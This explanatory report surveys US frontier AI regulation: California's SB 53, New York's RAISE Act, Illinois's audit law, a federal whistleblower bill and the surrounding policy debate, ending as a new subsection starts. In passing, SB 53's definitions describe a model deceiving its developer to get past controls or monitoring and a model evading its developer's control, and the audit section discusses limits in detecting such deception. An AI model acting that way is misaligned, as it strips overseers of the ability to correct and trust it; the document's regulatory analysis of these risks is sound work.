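# Are whistleblower protections and transparency rules enough to regulate frontier AI?

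## What the transparency and whistleblower laws require

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies train with very large amounts of computing power. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require those companies to publish how they manage the worst risks and to report serious incidents to the state. California and Illinois also forbid them to punish safety staff who warn of dangers. People disagree about whether these laws are enough to regulate the technology, a first step, or already too much.

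The disagreement is mostly about what should supplement disclosure. A *substantive rule* would govern how safe a developer must be, not only what it must disclose. *Verification* means that someone outside the company checks whether its safety claims are true and whether it follows its own plan; an audit is one form. *Strict liability* would make a developer pay for harm it caused even if it had not been careless, and a *safe harbor* would protect it from some lawsuits if it met a set standard. *Licensing* would require a company to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Congress could also override the states on all of this, which lawyers call *preemption*.

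### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried to enact a stronger law, SB 1047. The legislature passed the bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Developers of advanced models would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have needed a way to switch those models off. SB 1047 would also have required yearly audits by independent assessors and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

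Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and scale. It would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, but would not cover smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security". He did not list liability among his objections, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act, but he first wanted better evidence about where the technology was heading.

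Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported Newsom's announcement that he would work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers. He convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the group emphasized whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026.

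Newsom had objected to regulating models by scale, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers models based on the computing power used to train them. SB 53 differs from the earlier bill mainly in what a company must do once it crosses the threshold.

### What a California developer must do

SB 53 covers frontier developers and places its heavier duties only on large ones. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training count toward the total, so a company can pass the threshold by training an existing model further. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

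Each large developer must write and publish a *safety framework* (the statutory term is "frontier AI framework") that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. The framework must cover ten subjects. The developer must set out the thresholds at which it would treat a capability as dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe its governance, its response to incidents, its use of outside evaluators and of recognized standards, and its security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The last two subjects are when it will revise the framework and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it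 makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

None of these requirements sets a level of safety. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The framework is enforceable because the company has a separate duty to comply with whatever it has published. In effect, the developer writes its own rule and the state can fine it for breaking it. A company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones.

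The second public document is the *transparency report*, due no later than the release of each new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer need only give a contact channel, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in the "system card" that AI companies already publish with a new model. It may also redact trade secrets and details that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

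Developers must publish a report only when they release a model, so a model used only inside the company does not need one. Instead, large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries stay confidential. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement made reasonably and in good faith does not violate the law even if it turns out to be wrong.

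Nearly everything in SB 53 hangs on the term *catastrophic risk*, and the definition is narrow. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's model must stand to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. On top of that, the incident has to involve the model in one of these ways:

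- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition would not cover a model that harmed thousands of people one at a time. It also would not cover help that a user could find in much the same form in public sources, lawful activity of the federal government, or a crash in share prices.

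A *critical safety incident* is the event that a developer must report, and it takes four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get past controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

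A model deceiving its developer is the only kind of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report to the state even when it causes no harm. A developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if no harm follows, or a model that breaks out of a test environment without hurting anyone or deceiving the developer.

Frontier developers of every size must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. All of these reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from January 1, 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary every year.

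Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company just over the $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers takes in that much in less than a day. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

Earlier drafts were tougher, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the concessions legislators made to meet objections. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They also dropped the attorney general's proposed power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers; the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the legislature each year. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold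 for large developers rose from $100 million. Risk assessments of internal models became confidential instead of public, and several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the bill, as did AI safety, labor and civil society groups. The industry associations Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

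### Who can report, what, and to whom

A *whistleblower protection* is a legal ban on punishing workers who report specified dangers or violations through specified channels. SB 53's specifications narrow its protection considerably.

The main protection applies to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes safety staff but not engineers with other jobs, and legislators deliberately removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

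Covered employees can make a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The danger must meet the law's full definition of catastrophic risk, including the casualty threshold. A safety researcher who foresees an accident that might kill 20 people therefore does not qualify on the second ground, even with strong evidence.

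A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers. For reports to anyone on the list, the developer may not retaliate or use a contract or company policy to stop the report. It must also tell covered employees their rights.

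Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. They must share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter, except anyone the employee has accused.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, on terms that are fairly favorable to the employee. The employee must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons independent of the report. A judge can award attorney's fees and can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case is pending. An appeal does not suspend that order.

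Everyone else at the company must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of law, including violations of SB 53. They have no protection if they report a grave danger that breaks no law.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that version prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State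 Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the ban mostly with provisions from California's law, often word for word.

New York did add a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the act and require further reporting or publication, so the disclosure duties may grow without a new statute.

Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and gets access to unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its framework and disclosure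 duties, and the company then publishes a redacted copy of the findings.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Regulator with general rulemaking power | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
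| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois whistleblower section copies California's definition of a covered employee and its anonymous channel, but leaves out the provisions on burden of proof, attorney's fees and court orders. The act also bars private lawsuits over violations, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, and does not list retaliation among the offenses that carry a fine. Based on the text alone, an Illinois safety researcher who loses a job for speaking up would have to seek a remedy under the state's general Whistleblower Act.

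These differences may matter less than what the three statutes have in common. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the statutes amount to a de facto national standard because developers operate the same models across the country. But only California's is in force through the end of 2026.

### The federal whistleblower bill

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little help. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws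 protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, is a bill that would protect two kinds of report. The first concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The second concerns an "AI violation", which can be a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties. Workers would need only a reasonable belief in what they report, and Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, stresses that they would not need to prove anyone broke a law. But a danger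 counts only when someone has failed to respond to it appropriately, so an employee who warns of a hazard that the company is still assessing might face an argument over whether any failure had yet occurred.

In other respects the bill is much broader than SB 53. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, and sets no computing or revenue threshold for employers. Workers could report to supervisors, colleagues with the power to act, regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress.

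A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary did not reach a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The remedies include reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. No employment contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not require the worker to go through arbitration before seeking relief. An agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused could still exist, but the company could not use it to remove his protection for reporting to Congress or a regulator.

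Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025 with Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads the House companion, H.R. 3460, according to *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. Fisher Phillips also reported that more than 20 public interest organizations urged Congress to pass the bill in a letter of June 10, 2025. Its backers include the National Whistleblower Center and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president, Brad Carson, endorsed the bill in a statement from the Office of Senator Coons (2025).

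The bill has moved slowly despite broad support. In June 2026 it was still with the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, more than a year after it was introduced. That month Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On August 20 Sayidali and colleagues still described the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. By early December 2026 neither version was known to have become law, though it is unclear what happened to the amendment.

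## The case for stopping at disclosure, and the case against even that

The federal whistleblower bill would protect people who report grave dangers that aren't illegal. Kokotajlo and his co-signatories complained in their June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that existing protections didn't cover such reports.

They argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and have only weak obligations to share that information with governments. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements silence them.

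They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked the companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. That last request went well beyond SB 53, which protects no one for going to the press.

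Legislators could close the gap in the law by making the dangerous conduct illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower law would cover reports of it. Or they could protect warnings about danger even when no one has broken a law. Unlike the first option, the second doesn't require legislators to agree on what a safe company does, which helps explain why people who oppose safety standards can support it.

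### What Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on

Dean Ball, one of those people, was then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center and later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He and Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, but two weeks after Newsom vetoed it, they published a joint proposal in *Time*, "4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development" (2024).

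Ball and Kokotajlo started from uncertainty about how much AI would matter. Some forecasters expected it to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, while others expected machines more capable than people. The companies doing the most advanced research rarely published it, so the public could not tell which forecast looked better. Voters might back "clueless laws" that did harm, or fail to act when they should. A company might even build a system powerful enough to change the world more or less in secret. Disclosure would help in all of these cases, and they thought it had less potential to do damage than other kinds of regulation.

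They proposed four measures, which governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

- **New capabilities.** A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it got there, and a federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- **Training goals.** Each company would publish the principles it trains its models to follow, so that users could tell intended behavior from unintended behavior.
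- **Safety cases.** Each company would publish its reasons for believing that its models will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions. Regulators would not approve these documents, but outside scientists could criticize them.
- **Whistleblower protections.** Legislators would start from the final version of SB 1047, which protected employees who reported extreme risks as well as violations of law.

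SB 53 enacted only part of this. It does not require companies to publish their training goals, and a company that reaches a dangerous capability in-house reports its risk assessment to the state confidentially. Someone who thinks the law should stop at disclosure could still want much more disclosure than California requires.

The proposal also left open what should happen once the public has the information. A supporter of SB 1047 could treat the four measures as a minimum and add enforceable safety duties, while Ball thought they were close to the most regulation should do, at least until people understood the technology better.

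### The argument against safety standards

Ball gave his fullest reasons in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter from February 2026. He conceded that the public was relying mostly on "faith in the frontier labs", with no safety standards for their models and no cybersecurity rules for the companies. He still opposed imposing any. Together with a worry he raised in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, his argument comes to this:

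1. Nobody yet knows the right safety standards for frontier AI, and the technology will keep changing what is possible and desirable.
2. Officials who tried to write standards now would probably write bad ones, which could make safety practices worse.
3. Bad arrangements are hard to undo, so society could lock itself into them.
4. Therefore, governments should not impose substantive rules yet.

Not knowing the right standards is a better reason to stop at disclosure for some risks than for others. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a model will not deceive its developer, but protecting model weights from theft is largely computer security, a much older field. A legislature also needs to know less to set a minimum than to identify best practice. It could require companies to test whether a powerful model helps people make biological weapons before releasing it, and leave the choice of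 test to experts.

The premise can also go out of date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted it for 2023 and 2024. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that the risks had since become definite enough to regulate, especially because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Ball could rightly reply that recognizing a danger is easier than knowing which safeguard works against it. But that mainly counts against detailed technical rules, and less against rules such as a duty to test, which leaves much of the detail open.

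Ball claimed that officials would do a poor job, and his best evidence came a few months later. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up nominally voluntary testing of frontier models. Ball's *What Should Be Done*, written for Hyperdimensional late that month, describes what followed. The administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of US companies at the government's request. No company knew what it had to do to get permission, because the government had no standard. Officials had fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, within days of hiring him.

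This is strong evidence against letting an unprepared executive branch improvise, but weaker evidence against a statute with published criteria, adequate staff and a right of appeal. Officials also don't have to write the standards themselves. In financial accounting, Ball's favorite model, a private body writes the detailed standards under the supervision of a federal regulator.

The claim that bad rules are hard to undo is the weakest of the three. New York's legislators replaced their ban on unreasonably risky models before it took effect. The June restrictions did not prove permanent either, since both companies had newer models on general release by December 2026. Repealing a rule is harder once companies and officials have organized around it, but legislators can reduce that problem by setting expiry dates or letting an agency update the details.

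Waiting can also produce bad rules. Ball told Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". But in June he blamed officials who had spent a year playing down the risks, and recalled that AI policy experts had long wanted to inform the government early so that it wouldn't overreact later. When Mythos appeared, the federal government had no considered rules to apply and used the power most readily available. If a legislature waits for certainty, the first real decision may fall to whoever is in office during a scare.

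### From disclosure to verification

Ball's view of disclosure laws has been fairly steady. He opposed SB 1047, and a year later, in August 2025, he praised SB 53's drafters for their restraint and respect for technical reality. But he has changed his mind about whether disclosure works without anyone to check it.

In the February Hyperdimensional essay, he considered two criticisms of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. One was that the laws prescribe no safeguards, which he thought was arguably a strength. The other was that nobody verifies whether companies follow their own frameworks, which he found harder to dismiss. If a law lets each company write its own rules, its effect depends almost entirely on whether the company follows them.

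He compared the situation to a law that made Walmart publish its income but provided no auditors, so investors would have no good reason to believe the figure. He cited the public dispute over whether OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex as an example of what happens when no trusted institution can settle such questions. Even so, he thought legislators had probably been right to drop the audit provisions from early drafts of both laws, because they had not worked out who would do the audits or who would supervise the auditors. He expected the time for independent verification to come "over the coming year or two".

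By late June Ball wanted Congress to start building it. *What Should Be Done* opposes the improvised federal licensing, partly because companies recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, so each week of delay is expensive. He also feared that if only the government and a few large companies could use the best models, they would gain too much power. He had already discussed with Lawfare, a legal publication, why the executive branch lacked clear authority to make such vetting mandatory.

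He proposed instead turning the state disclosure laws into federal law and having government-approved private expert bodies audit the companies. A company that passed might receive a safe harbor in liability cases. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it uses AI to build better AI, because a model can matter a great deal before its release.

Readers of Hyperdimensional could object that such auditors would only check a company against its own rules, and Ball called this a legitimate criticism. He answered that the companies are currently best placed to write good rules, and that auditors could help develop common standards after a few years. He also acknowledged that governments might require the largest developers to hold a certificate to operate. That would be very close to licensing. The main differences from the system he was attacking would be that private experts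 would examine the companies and the companies would know the criteria.

In February, Ball had declared that he advised an AI auditing institute without pay and held a small stake in an AI insurance startup. His job at OpenAI is a larger interest. He announced on June 18 that he would start on July 6 as Head of Strategic Futures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026). His team works on legislative proposals and on OpenAI's internal governance. He wrote *What Should Be Done* between the announcement and his first day, and said it did not represent the company's views, officially or unofficially. His turn toward verification came months before the announcement, so the job does not obviously explain it. Still, readers have more reason to be wary of what he writes about frontier policy now that OpenAI pays him to shape it.

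### Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for more

Anthropic's July 2025 transparency framework proposed that the largest developers publish their safety plans and test results, and that lying about compliance be illegal. The ban on lying partly answered the Right to Warn complaint, because once a false safety claim breaks the law, ordinary whistleblower protections cover an employee who reports it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, saying it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime.

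Amodei has since said that Anthropic always meant transparency to come first. Companies would disclose what they found, and legislators would use that evidence to write narrow rules once the dangers became clearer. In his June essay, he argued that the dangers were now clear enough, and compared frontier models to airplanes. He proposed that qualified outsiders test each powerful model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

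He went further in the fall. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- outside evaluators embedded in companies with access like an employee's
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
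- pacing of the frontier as a whole

SB 53 covers part of the risk-assessment element and little of the rest. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

OpenAI was initially less willing to accept state regulation. In March 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary federal partnership that would shield developers from state AI laws. That August it urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had joined the European Union's code of practice or signed a testing agreement with the federal government.

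By June 2026 OpenAI was praising the state laws it had hoped to avoid. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 the foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint". OpenAI wanted Congress to add yearly independent audits, security requirements for model weights, and a mandatory CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released. Under this proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a release, and a developer could release the model if the evaluation ran late. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

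The clearest difference between the two companies that June was thus whether the government could block a release. Anthropic's plan gave it that power, while OpenAI's let a company publish its response to a damning evaluation and release the model anyway. OpenAI's plan was still mostly disclosure, though with better information, some of it produced by an outside party.

Much also depends on institutions that barely exist. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critic observed that the obligations OpenAI lists have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. OpenAI did acknowledge that CAISI would need money, staff and legal authority before taking on new duties.

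OpenAI changed its position again on November 30, the same day as Amodei. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, endorsed limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and offered a starting point for shared safety standards. A limit on capability is a substantive rule, although a company statement supporting one is not binding.

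### The case against even disclosure

Other critics think the states already went too far with SB 53. They include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, his firm Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks, who was the White House's lead AI adviser when the law passed. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would hurt startups. The trade groups that fought SB 53 made some of the same arguments.

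Some of these critics are *accelerationists*, who believe that faster technological progress is the surest way to improve human life. Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that if AI is slowed, people will die from diseases, accidents and wars that better AI would have prevented. On this view, even a modest regulatory burden needs a stronger justification than the possibility of a catastrophe that has never happened.

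Disclosure laws expose companies to legal risk, which is a more serious burden than the cost of writing the documents. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford to write them, and OpenAI had published its safety policy voluntarily for more than two years before SB 53 applied. But vague promises are legally safer than precise ones, so a disclosure law could leave the public with less useful information than voluntary publication did. The exemption for smaller companies does not answer this objection, which is about the largest companies.

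**A patchwork of state laws**  State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and a company that serves the whole country cannot easily build a different model for each state. Lawyers at Andreessen Horowitz have argued that some state AI bills would violate constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce. The patchwork objection is fairly weak against the frontier laws, which are mostly copied from one another. It will get stronger if New York's new office uses its rulemaking power to require different reports, or if other states follow Illinois on audits but set their own terms.

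**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media platforms to report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. Courts are more lenient when a company must disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, and a report that someone stole a model's weights probably qualifies. A company's opinion about whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe is harder to classify, so the safety framework and risk summaries are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the incident reports.

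Critics predicted that disclosure would be a first step toward heavier regulation, and so far they have been right. Illinois required audits within a year of SB 53's signing. Anthropic had openly supported transparency as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and it now wants the government to be able to block releases.

Whether that counts against disclosure depends on why the demands grew. If the laws created a lobby for regulation regardless of the evidence, the critics have a point. If the models became more dangerous, then legislators responded to new information, as Ball and Kokotajlo had hoped. The events of June 2026 favor the second explanation. The heaviest control so far came from an administration that had been hostile to state disclosure laws. Seven months earlier, a draft executive order had dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion." Andreessen blamed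 the crackdown on people who had warned about AI, but Ball replied that the technology's progress had driven it.

### Where federal preemption stands

The critics' main remedy is for Congress to override the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those that might compel speech unconstitutionally. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so preemption still required an act of Congress.

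The 2026 bills offered the critics a worse bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that on June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, large developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Ball called it imperfect but "a giant leap" for Congress.

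In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a stricter bill. It would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under it, a company that found SB 53 burdensome would escape that law only by accepting a far more powerful federal regulator.

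Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, and the state laws still stood. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. The critics probably had their best chance of preemption without new federal duties in 2025, when 99 senators voted against it.

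## The case for audits, liability or licensing

A developer can publish a weak safety framework, follow it and comply fully with SB 53. Most people who want more than disclosure start from this objection, whatever remedy they prefer.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in November 2025, calls California's law a good first step but argues that nothing in it stops a large company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company can drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of its commitments. SB 53 also does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. ARI expected the state to learn of broken promises only through the press, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions.

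ARI's reading is legally correct. Embarrassment would probably deter a company from publishing an empty plan, but not from publishing a vague one. ARI cited New York's RAISE Act as better, but that was before New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky models.

Supporters of SB 53 also expect more to follow. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law, that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build up outside evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Ball was one of their advisers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

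### What an audit can and can't establish

Under the Illinois audit requirement, which starts in January 2028, the auditor must explain any material departure from the act's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements. The company may not make payment depend on the result, but it chooses and pays the auditor. It may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises without copying them. State officials can see the auditor's report on request, but only with the company's redactions.

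A company can satisfy Illinois's requirements by complying with an equivalent federal regime, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the federal regime must also require independent audits. California and New York do not set this condition.

How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor gets to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in these companies, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance:

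| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | When feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Already piloted |
| 2: Moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
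| 3: High | Several years | All model internals; any system, process or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware and facilities, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at those levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch a company deliberately deceiving them. An employee who knows about the deception could expose it, so audits don't make whistleblower protections redundant. The fourth level even includes bounties for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power.

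Illinois doesn't specify a level. Its auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. That could support a thorough review of documents, but the act doesn't mention testing models or interviewing staff.

A common objection is that companies will capture their auditors. An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, but Illinois creates no such body.

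California has started on that part. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither law has yet led to an audit of a model, and the registry need not be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Illinois will therefore require audits a year before California has to finish its registry.

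The other objection, which Ball called legitimate, is that auditors will only check a company against its own rules. An audit mandate may give companies another reason to keep their promises vague. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors also judge companies against industry best practice, which would help once a best practice exists. Until then, an Illinois audit can show that a company followed its rules but not that the rules were adequate.

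Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They want continuous monitoring and a new review after each major release or serious incident.

### Auditors and "speed limits" in California

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced two separate bills that go further than Illinois.

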